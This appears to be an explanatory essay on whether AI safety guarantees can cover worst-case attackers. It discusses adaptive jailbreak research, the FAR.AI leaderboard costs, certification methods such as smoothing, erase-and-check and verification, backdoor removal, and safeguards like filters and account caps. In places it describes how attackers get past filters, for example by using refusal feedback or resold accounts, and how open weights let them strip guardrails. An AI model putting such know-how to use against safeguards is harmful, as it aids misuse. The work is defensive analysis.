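Repeating the search with a new team gives stronger evidence. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. By Kaur's rule, the developer should release it only if the evidence cuts the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of at least 100. If two independent searches each find 90% of failures and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing in both would be just enough, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. However, teams that use similar methods will tend to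 miss the same failures, so the second search would add much less evidence.

People can easily overestimate how thorough a search was. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to the defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

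An attack adapted to a defence is not necessarily strong. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a standard attack on a defence called Progent succeeded 4.2% of the time, and one adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6%. The paper concludes only that Progent withstood that particular adaptive attack. An attacker could still use the standard attack, so the lower figure is no reason to expect a success rate below 4.2%.

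Real attackers have limited time and money, so a search that uses more of both and finds no failure is reassuring, even if it proves nothing about the worst case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that for some models the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours, which might deter a curious teenager but not a determined group.

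Cryptographers also rely on attackers having limited resources, but they aim for systems that would take far more computing power to break than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence does not offer that kind of protection if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within 24 hours.

A comparison between models can also show whether a search was strong enough to be informative. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions. The attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the search succeeded against two leading models, its lack of success against the other two is more informative than it would be alone. It would be less informative if those two have different kinds of weakness from the models that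 broke.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the results of such searches can depend heavily on who the testers are, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they run and what tools the model can use. A developer should therefore report these details along with the result. For example, it could write: "Using ordinary customer accounts, two teams that shared no notes each spent 500 hours looking for a request that would make version 3 write working ransomware. Neither found one. Each team had previously found such a request in nine of ten models where we had planted one." Someone with more time, better access or a new method might still succeed.

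The statement also needs to define what counts as a failure. In June 2026, SC Media reported that a public contest to break the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only for specific, simpler tasks, and no universal ones. Anthropic concluded that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

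A researcher soon claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. As Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the examples had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Whether giving out such information counts as a failure depends on the definition of failure, and a developer who publishes that definition before the search begins leaves less room for dispute.

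## When a high rate does yield a worst-case guarantee

Some systems turn a high success rate on random inputs into a guarantee for every input, including those an adversary chooses. Whether a system can do this depends on what the rate averages over.

### Who makes the random choice

Compare two claims about a system that picks its answers partly at random:

- For every input, the system succeeds with probability at least 99.9%.
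- For 99.9% of inputs, the system succeeds.

The claims differ in the order of their quantifiers, phrases such as "for every" and "for most". In the first claim, someone picks an input before the system makes its random choices, and the 99.9% is an average over those choices alone. The claim therefore covers even the worst input an attacker could pick. In the second claim, the 99.9% is an average over inputs, so it may not hold for the particular input an attacker picks.

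The uniform chatbot has a high chance of refusing each harmful request, so it satisfies the first claim, while the weak-spot chatbot satisfies only the second. Suppose a developer runs each chatbot three times independently on every request and refuses the request unless at least two runs comply. The uniform chatbot's failure rate falls from one in 1,000 to about three in a million on every request, and an attacker's chance of success within 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to 0.3%. Repetition doesn't help the weak-spot chatbot, because all three runs comply with the one request that defeats it.

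A developer can strengthen a worst-case guarantee with little effort, but random tests support only a claim about the rate of safe behaviour. For some mathematical functions, there is a way to turn a high rate of correct answers into a worst-case guarantee.

### Correcting a program that is usually right

In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to correct programs that fail on some inputs without knowing which ones. Their simplest case is a linear function, one where f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b).

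For example, let f(x) be the remainder when 7x is divided by 101, with x between 0 and 100 and all sums taken modulo 101. Suppose a program P computes f correctly for 100 of the 101 inputs, or 99%, but returns 0 for x = 5, where the right answer is 35. An attacker who knows this will always send 5.

To compute f(x) for x = 5, the corrector draws a random number r and returns P(x + r) − P(r) instead of P(x). If r is 30, P returns 43 for 35 and 8 for 30, so the corrector returns 43 − 8 = 35. This is right because f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x) for any linear function. The answer would be wrong only if r were 0 or 5, because one of the two inputs to P would then be 5.

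The same reasoning works for any x and any set of errors. Since r is uniformly random, so is x + r, whatever x the attacker picked. Each query therefore has a 1% chance of hitting an error, and the chance that at least one of the two does is at most 2%. This bound holds even though the two queries depend on each other. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states more generally that if a program disagrees with a linear function on a share ε of inputs, the corrector's error on every input is at most a constant times ε.

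A 2% chance of error is still too high if an attacker can try repeatedly, but voting reduces it quickly. If the corrector makes 21 fresh draws, which takes 42 runs of P, and returns the most common answer, it can fail only when at least 11 draws go wrong, which has a probability of about 6 × 10^(−14). After a billion attempts, an attacker would have only about a 0.006% chance of having seen a wrong answer.

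Random testing measures the error rate that this guarantee depends on. The attacker chooses x but cannot control what P receives, because the corrector always sends P uniformly random inputs, like those in the test. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also showed how to test P without a list of correct answers. The tester draws random a and b and checks whether P(a) + P(b) = P(a + b). As *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* explains, a program that differs from every linear function on a large fraction of inputs will often fail this check.

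Random self-reducibility makes correction possible. A function is random self-reducible if you can quickly compute its value at any input from its values at uniformly random inputs. According to *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024), Blum and his co-authors showed that every such function has a self-corrector.

Richard Lipton found that the permanent of a matrix has this property too. For each way of choosing one entry from every row and column, we multiply the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Suppose we want the permanent of an n × n matrix A, modulo a large prime. We draw a random matrix B and consider A + tB for different numbers t. Its permanent is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so the values at n + 1 points determine it everywhere, including at t = 0, where it equals the permanent of A. For any nonzero t, A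 + tB is uniformly random.

A 10 × 10 matrix needs 11 queries, so a program that is wrong on 1% of matrices gives a wrong result at most 11% of the time, and voting can reduce this further. A 100 × 100 matrix needs 101 queries, so at the same error rate the bound is 101%, which guarantees nothing. The required success rate therefore depends on the number of queries.

If no efficient program can solve a self-correctable problem on every input, then no efficient program can solve it on nearly all inputs either, because a corrector would turn a program that works on nearly all inputs into one that works on every input. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes this as a link between worst-case and average-case difficulty.

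#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The same idea can protect some machine-learning models from backdoors that no efficient test can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

As in the loan example, a customer buys a model that is accurate on random inputs, but the company that trained it may have planted errors. In one version of the problem, the true answer is close to a linear function of n numbers, and the inputs fill a bounded region. The original corrector does not work in this version because it adds a random point to the attacker's input, and the sum may fall outside the region, where nobody has tested the model.

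Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two random points that lie on a straight line with the attacker's input, chosen so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region. The model is therefore probably accurate at both, and extending the line through its two answers gives an estimate for the attacker's input. They repeat this and take the median, which removes the effect of occasional bad answers.

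The extension magnifies small errors by a factor that grows with n. To guarantee an error of at most 1 with 100 input numbers, the basic method needs a model that is within 0.0005 of the linear function on most inputs. But the number of queries does not grow with n, and the customer needs no new training data.

The customer can check the model's average accuracy with a random sample. The remaining assumption, that the true answers follow a simple pattern, is about the world rather than the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees, and say they know of no general criterion for which patterns are simple enough.

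### Letting noisy copies vote

Image labels follow no such algebraic law, but a weaker kind of structure is available. Randomised smoothing relies on the fact that a slightly altered image with a lot of noise added looks much like the original with the same amount of noise added. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for smoothing with the Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation σ that Ford and colleagues studied, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

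The method starts with any classifier, called the base classifier. To label an image, the smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of it, runs the base classifier on each, and returns the most common label. Suppose the base classifier labels a share p of all possible noisy copies "panda", where p is more than half. An attacker then changes the image to one at a straight-line distance L from the original. The guarantee depends on how far this change can lower the share of "panda" labels.

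Cohen and colleagues answer this by finding the worst base classifier that is consistent with p. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, so that the change pushes the noisy copies straight towards the boundary. For this classifier, the new share is

Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) − L/σ),

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, and Φ^(−1) reverses it. No other base classifier with the same p can do worse. The share stays above one half, so the vote stays the same, as long as L is less than

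σ × Φ^(−1)(p).

The table gives this radius for σ = 0.5, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Share of noisy copies with the same label, p | Radius within which the vote cannot change |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

A change of length 1 can move one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or shift 1,000 values by 8 steps each on a scale of 255.

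The guarantee covers the vote but not the base classifier. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.1 and errors on 1% of noisy images, at least half of the noisy images were within 0.23 of an image that the base classifier gets wrong. The certified radius is also 0.23, so no change to the original image smaller than that can alter the vote. If a developer certifies the vote but deploys the base classifier alone to save time, the certificate does not apply to the deployed system.

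#### Estimating p from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius, and issued no certificate if the bound was one half or less. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 99.993%, which limits the radius to roughly 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds.

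Ordinary use is faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The classifier declines to answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause close votes, so the guarantee rules out most wrong answers but not refusals to answer. That may be acceptable for a system that can safely refuse.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, at 1.0 for 37%, and at 3.0 for 12%. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate even without an attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% at the noise level used for radius 0.5 to 44% at the level used for radius 3.0.

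These percentages are again averages over images. The 49% means that for about half of the test images, no change of length below 0.5 will produce a wrong label. An image's certificate is a worst-case guarantee against an attacker who must start from that image, but an attacker who can choose the starting image will pick one of the other 51%.

A certificate also shows only that the label is stable, so the label may still be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a dishonest trainer can corrupt a model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of one chosen input while barely changing its average accuracy. Smoothing would then reliably return the wrong answer, because all its queries stay close to that input. Self-correction avoids this by sending the model typical inputs from the whole region.

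### Proving properties of the network

A guarantee can also come from a mathematical proof, without using a success rate. A neural network is a long formula, and a verification program can sometimes prove that its output satisfies a condition for every input in a set. The best programs start from the range of permitted inputs and calculate bounds on the output of each layer in turn. If the final bounds satisfy the condition, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and recalculates the bounds, until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time.

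*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between such programs. The table lists some of the problems set for them.

| Network | Parameters | Condition to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers for simple machines | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within a bounded range |
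| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten conditions on the advice given, over ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of 1 step in 255 to every colour value |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The controllers come closest to a complete worst-case guarantee because their proofs cover the whole bounded range of states that a controller might face. Each proof for the image classifiers covers only one photograph and small changes to it.

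How hard a network is to verify depends on its type and the condition being checked, as well as its size. The vision transformers are tiny, yet their designers had to use fewer layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, and the networks label only about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger, but some of its verification problems involve changing a single pixel.

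Even when networks are trained to be easy to verify, the share of inputs with a proven guarantee is well below ordinary accuracy. One network labelled 83.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved that 66.0% would keep their correct label if every colour value moved by up to 2 steps in 255. It reached no verdict on another 6.6% within 1,000 seconds. A wider version of the network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the program proved this guarantee for only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%.

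A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 programs in the contest's regular track returned at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, while the program in fourth place did so 94 times. Rounding is one source of error, because the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic but computers use a limited number of digits. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every program to output a proof that others can check.

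#### How far verification reaches into language

One set of problems in the contest involved text. A company might want to guarantee that its chatbot recognises when someone asks whether it is human. In these problems, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a separate network of about 4,000 parameters uses them to sort the sentence into one of two classes. The designers generated many rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box containing all their number lists. The programs then had to prove that the network labels every point in the box correctly.

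Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but most of them do not correspond to any sentence. It may still miss a rewording that nobody generated, because that rewording's numbers could lie outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first input-to-output verification of a complete language model with 124 million parameters, GPT-2 small. They allowed tiny changes to the numbers that represent each word. The largest were 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the result does not cover replacing even one word. The result is also weaker than a full proof because they estimated part of the error by sampling, though they doubled that estimate as a safety margin.

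Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with sets large enough to include synonyms, but had to analyse each layer separately because verification programs "do not scale yet to the full model". They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. Faster programs would not help in those cases, because the prediction does change and so cannot be proved stable.

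Verifying a chatbot would also require a condition that a computer can check, such as one output being larger than another, and nobody has written a formula for "this answer helps someone build a weapon". The developer could use a classifier's verdict instead, but would then again be relying on a judge that can make mistakes.

### Certificates for text

Researchers have also designed certificates for the words an attacker can change. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presented an early one, erase-and-check, which protects against text that an attacker adds to a harmful request.

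The method needs a safety filter that labels a message harmful or safe. In the simplest version, the method runs the filter on the whole message, then on the message without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system rejects the message. Suppose the filter flags a plain harmful request, and an attacker appends up to d tokens to it. One of the versions checked is then the plain request, so the system rejects the message whatever the added tokens are.

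The filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests is therefore a lower limit on the system's accuracy under this attack. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, this accuracy was 92% on a public set of harmful requests. A smaller classifier flagged all of them, but its training data included requests from the same collection.

Covering more kinds of edit takes many more checks. The calculations below assume a message of 100 tokens and d = 20.

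| Where the attacker can add tokens | Number of versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | About 2,000 |
| Anywhere, not necessarily together | More than 10^20 |

More checks also give more chances to reject a harmless message. With additions at the end and d = 20, the Llama 2 version still labelled 97% of harmless messages correctly. But if each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a system that made 2,000 checks per message would reject 86% of harmless messages.

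Erase-and-check does not protect against rewording. An attacker who rewords a request adds nothing for the system to erase, so the filter has to recognise the new wording on its own. The 92% is an average over a fixed set of requests, so an attacker can look for a request among the other 8%.

#### Smoothing for text

Other methods adapt randomised smoothing to text. Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) describes SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a message, randomly changes some characters in each, and uses a majority vote to decide whether an attack has succeeded. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds in practice, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It uses a weaker assumption that allows some attacks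 to still work, and fits the new guarantee to data from two known kinds of attack.

The milder assumption is more realistic, but it is still an assumption about attacks. Cohen and colleagues needed no such assumption, because their theorem covers every change below a certain length. Neither version of the SmoothLLM guarantee covers an attack message that still works after many random character changes.

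*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to give a guarantee against any replacement of a limited number of tokens. The system shows the model many random selections of a message's tokens and decides by vote whether to refuse. An attacker's replacements can affect only the selections that include them.

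The approach is sound, but the theorem as printed is not. In the paper's preferred setting, each selection keeps 70% of the tokens. If an attacker replaces one token in a message of 100, that token appears in 70% of the selections. A model that complied whenever it saw the new token would reverse even a unanimous vote to refuse, yet the printed condition would certify that vote as safe. The paper's own proof leads to a stricter condition, which no vote can meet at this setting. Its certified radii therefore do not follow. (The paper also measured a fall in the success of one standard attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, which does not depend on the theorem.)

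A correct guarantee requires selections that usually avoid the attacker's tokens. Suppose each selection keeps ten of 100 tokens. If the attacker replaces five, a random selection avoids them all 58% of the time, so the attacker can change at most 42% of the votes. A refusal is then safe if more than about 92% of selections voted for it before the attack. With six replacements the requirement rises to about 98%, and with seven no guarantee is possible.

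However, ten words picked at random from a message often don't show what the sender wants. Cheng and colleagues tested the model on a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%. It scored 34% when given only 10% of the tokens and 68% when given 70%.

### What the guarantees have in common

In all of these successes, a known structure links the input an attacker chooses to something the developer has already established. For a linear function, the link is the rule that f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). For smoothing, it is the overlap between the noisy copies of two similar images. Erase-and-check works because deleting the attacker's additions recovers the plain request, and verification relies on the network's formula.

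Nobody knows of a structure of this kind for harmful requests in general. Self-correction would need a way to combine any request with a random one, as we can add a random number to any number, so that the right responses to typical requests determine the right response to the original.

If a program replaced each message with a random rewording, drawn from the same distribution for all messages with the same meaning, the attacker's exact words would have no effect. A high refusal rate over the rewordings of one harmful request would then protect against every phrasing of it. The attacker could still choose which request to make, so the developer would need a high rate for each meaning and not just on average. However, the rewording program would probably also be a language model, and an attacker could look for messages that it handles badly.

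A guarantee that relies on random choices holds only if the attacker cannot predict them. In the example with multiplication by 7, suppose an attacker learns that the corrector's next r will be 30. The attacker can then send x = 76. Because 76 + 30 is 106, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 101, the corrector queries P at its weak spot and returns 93 instead of 27. A developer who draws r once and reuses it to save time takes the same risk. A system that can check every possibility, as erase-and-check does for additions at the end of a message, needs no randomness.

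The attacker's changes must also have a limit. Smoothing allows changes up to a certain length, and erase-and-check allows up to d extra tokens. Self-correction allows any input from the set on which the algebraic rule holds, provided the attacker cannot alter the program between queries. A public chatbot usually accepts any text up to a maximum length, which allows far more changes than any of these text certificates cover. Developers cannot make harmful requests obey an algebraic rule, but they can restrict what users send.

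## Limiting the cases an attacker can reach

A developer who cannot remove every failure from a chatbot can still make the failures harder to reach. The usual safeguards change one or more of four things: the cases an attacker can reach, the number of attempts, the feedback from each attempt, and the cost.

| Safeguard | What it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Reachable set: some requests never get to the model | Harmful requests that the filter misses |
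| Output filter | Reachable set: some answers never get to the user | Harmful answers that the filter misses |
| Same refusal message every time | Feedback | Practice on other systems |
| Identity check | Cost of an account | Borrowed and resold accounts |
| Attempt limit | Number of tries per account | More accounts |
| Account ban | Number of tries, and the cost of continuing | New accounts |
| Patch | Reachable set, once the developer knows of a failure | Failures the developer has not seen |

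### Filters

Suppose a model complies with 1% of attacks and an output filter misses 5% of harmful answers. If the filter is equally likely to miss any harmful answer, 0.05% of attacks succeed. A second filter that also misses 5% would cut this to 0.0025% if the two made independent mistakes, but would not help if both missed the same answers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to a podcast interview with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, reports that many developers now use probes, which look for signs of harm in a model's internal activity and take little compute to run. It warns that safeguards that rely on the same internal activity can fail together.

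Feedback can also weaken a pair of filters. If each filter independently lets through one attack in 100, an attacker needs about 10,000 attempts on average to get past both. But if the refusal message shows which filter blocked the request, the attacker may be able to get past them one at a time, in about 200 attempts.

Long tasks favour the defender. If a project needs 50 harmful answers and each has a 90% chance of getting past the filters, the chance that all 50 get past is about 0.5%, assuming independence. Gleave, who has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade, changed his mind for a similar reason. He now thinks that defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over many turns, because the model has to keep complying for thousands of words without triggering any monitor.

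A wider filter also blocks more harmless requests. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service classified this as a biology question and switched to another model. He thinks a filter this wide can work for biology but not for cybersecurity, where malicious code can look much like ordinary systems code.

Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of input and output filters, used 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing use by about 24%. In an earlier test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a stricter prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic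 then opened the improved version to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

The filters cut the average success rate about twentyfold, but deliberate search still found inputs that got past them. At a success rate of 4.4% per attempt, an attacker making 20 independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

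### Twenty attempts per account

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the provider closes an account after 20 harmful attempts. The formula for repeated attempts then gives an attacker with one account about a 2% chance of at least one success. With 100 accounts, the attacker can make 2,000 attempts, and the chance rises to about 86%.

These figures assume that every attempt has the same 0.1% chance, regardless of earlier attempts. Against the weak-spot chatbot, extra accounts would not help with any particular goal. If the attacker uses what they learn from failures on the next account, 86% is too low.

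The cap is useful only if accounts are costly. Let a be the price of an account, k the number of attempts it allows and p the chance of success per attempt. When k × p is small, the average cost of a success is about

a/(k × p).

In the example, the attacker needs about 50 accounts on average. That costs $25 if accounts are 50 cents each, $1,000 if they are $20, and $50,000 if they are $1,000. A developer can raise the attacker's cost tenfold by making accounts ten times more expensive, cutting the cap to two attempts, or making the model ten times harder to break.

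Accounts are often cheap. Anthropic stopped accepting customers based in China, but Gleave says "everyone I know in China has a Claude account", because resellers supply them. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit instead of identity checks, so that going through many accounts is expensive but nobody has to give their name. This works only if banned customers lose their deposits, so the provider also needs a way to refund people it bans by mistake.

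A cap also applies only to the attempts that the provider recognises. If its monitoring catches half of them, an account allows about 40 attempts before it closes, and the chance of success rises to about 4%. If the 100 accounts belong to 100 strangers who each use theirs to the limit, there is still an 86% chance that at least one of them succeeds, and no identity check would detect anything unusual.

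Patching works best against narrow failures. One patch would fix the weak-spot chatbot, which fails on a single request, but the uniform chatbot has no particular request to patch. The patch also has to carry over to the next version. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026), attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. One of these attacks was a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor, and it still worked without changes.

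### A safe system with an unsafe model inside

A filter masks the model's disposition to comply with some requests, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. Turyn distinguishes the glass, which is disposed to break when dropped, from the larger object made up of the glass and its bubble wrap, which is not. Similarly, a filtered service may be safe even though the model inside it keeps its potential to give harmful answers. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* offers software for measuring the gap between what a model could produce and what its safeguards let it produce.

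Some testers already assess a model's safety separately from the safeguards around it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through the API that other companies' software uses and through the public chat window. It counts the difference in results as the safety that the consumer product adds. Artificial Analysis reports refusals by the API separately from refusals by the model.

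Lewis held that dispositions are intrinsic, so exact duplicates always share them. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some are extrinsic, meaning that duplicates can differ in them. For example, a key that can open a certain door loses that power when someone changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. "Nobody can get a harmful answer out of this model" also describes an extrinsic property, because two identical copies of the model can differ in it if one runs behind filters and the other runs on an attacker's own computer.

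A follower of Lewis can reply that the safety is intrinsic to the whole service, including its filters. This is reasonable for filters but not for account limits, because their effect depends on what resellers outside the service charge. If the price of an account falls from $20 to 50 cents, the service becomes 40 times cheaper to attack without any change to its software.

An extrinsic claim can stop being true when the surroundings change. In Turyn's example, an interior designer thinking of an ordinary home correctly says that a television set is disposed to break when dropped, while a construction worker thinking of a construction site correctly says that it is not. Releasing a model's weights changes the model's surroundings. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without filters, caps or bans, make as many attempts as their computing budget allows, and study the model's internal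 workings for feedback. If the developer publishes a patch, they don't have to install it.

In practice, the remaining protection is weak. eWeek's *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* covers one demonstration, and Gleave says that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading model with public weights. Smaller changes can also invalidate a claim. If a developer turns off the filters for an approved laboratory, the figures it published for the filtered service do not apply to that laboratory's access.

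### What it costs to break a leading model

In July 2026 FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares four leading models by the cost of breaking them reliably. The researchers assembled 1,500 attacks, mostly from publicly known techniques. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations of techniques at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The researchers used 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

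An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 goals in a domain. To save money, the team first tried every attack on eight goals per domain and dropped it for that domain if it succeeded on fewer than four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more goals, then tested those that succeeded on at least half on the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
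|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are for an attack that works in at least one domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model, so "broke for under $300" does not apply to biology. The technical report found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 even with the expert's choices, so it does not support the claim in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain.

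The amounts also depend on how they are calculated. For cyber attacks on Grok, the launch statement gives $24, the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An estimate that accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable gives $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick first screening. The ranking of the models stays the same.

#### What "held" means

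Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held" in the sense that none of the 1,500 attacks got harmful answers to at least 75% of the goals in any domain. An attack that succeeded on 50 of the 72 goals, or 69%, would not have counted. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which it describes as particularly effective against the most robust models but too expensive to run at this scale.

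The automated judge can also miss successful attacks. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of them. If it missed the same share everywhere, an attack that worked on 95% of goals would score only about 73% and would not count as universal. The check could not measure how often the judge misses successes against the developers whose models resisted attack. It included 200 randomly chosen answers from older Claude and GPT models, but after a second review, people counted none of them as a successful attack. That is reassuring about the models, but it left no successes on which to test the judge.

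The $14,000 is a lower bound, based on the rule of three, on the average amount an attacker would spend on the model's answers before finding an attack that works. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.3% of the attacks in that pool do, so someone drawing from it would need more than 330 on average. A lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 0.3% of attacks worked, someone with a tenth of the average budget would have about a 10% chance of finding one.

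The first edition shows how quickly such results go out of date. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 but none against Grok 4.5, which was tested two weeks later. The numbers for Grok 4.5 in the other four domains, however, were similar or higher. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear. The July results do not cover Google DeepMind's later Gemini 4 Neon, for which Gray Swan reports a 6.2% chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards against biological misuse. This per-attempt rate cannot be compared with a count of universal jailbreaks.

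#### A minimum standard

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a model needs reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack from the listed families reliably gets usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. The standard covers only attacks that do not adapt, and other developers already use defences against all the attacks it covers.

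Timm and colleagues say that failing the standard shows that a model's safeguards are below the state of the art, but passing does not show that the model is secure. This is reasonable because one reliable break is enough to show that a model falls short, while no number of failed attacks can prove that it is secure. A government buying AI services could use the standard to rule out weak products, but would need other evidence to choose among those that pass.

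### Is it idle to ask for the worst case?

One might object that demanding a worst-case standard is pointless because no deployed chatbot meets one. According to Davies, testers broke every system they examined. The notes on Gleave's interview say that a determined expert would need only weeks to break even the models that held up on FAR.AI's leaderboard. A standard that every product fails cannot help customers choose or developers improve.

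This is a good objection to demanding that nobody can ever break a system, but a worst-case claim can have limits. For example, a developer could claim that no attacker of a given kind can break the system for less than a given cost, up to a given date. That claim still covers whichever request those attackers choose, so it differs from an average over ordinary traffic. Systems differ in how well they meet such a claim, and developers can improve them. Davies found that a model's resistance to jailbreaks had little to do with its general capability, and attributed gains in resistance to investment in safeguards.

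The leaderboard supports a weaker claim of this kind: "In July 2026, an attacker who drew at random from this pool of attacks would have needed to spend more than $14,000 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5." Readers who skip any part of this claim can be misled.

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. An expert might therefore expect to succeed about 12 times as quickly as someone using random attacks, and one who adapted the attacks to Grok might do better still. The leaderboard gives no such ratio for the two models on which neither method found a universal jailbreak.

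Whether a model counts as broken also depends on the definition of a break. In June 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to a reported break of a model that the leaderboard still listed as unbroken a month later. The report and the leaderboard can both be right, because an attack may work on some requests without reaching 75% of a domain, may lie outside FAR.AI's pool, or may have stopped working after a patch.

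The cost covers the model's answers but not the attacker's time or the tools, which FAR.AI had already built. Someone starting from nothing could spend much more. The cost per person could also be much lower, because a universal jailbreak can be shared and reused. If one person pays $14,000 to find it and shares it with 1,000 others, the cost is about $14 each, and they can all use it until the developer notices and patches it.

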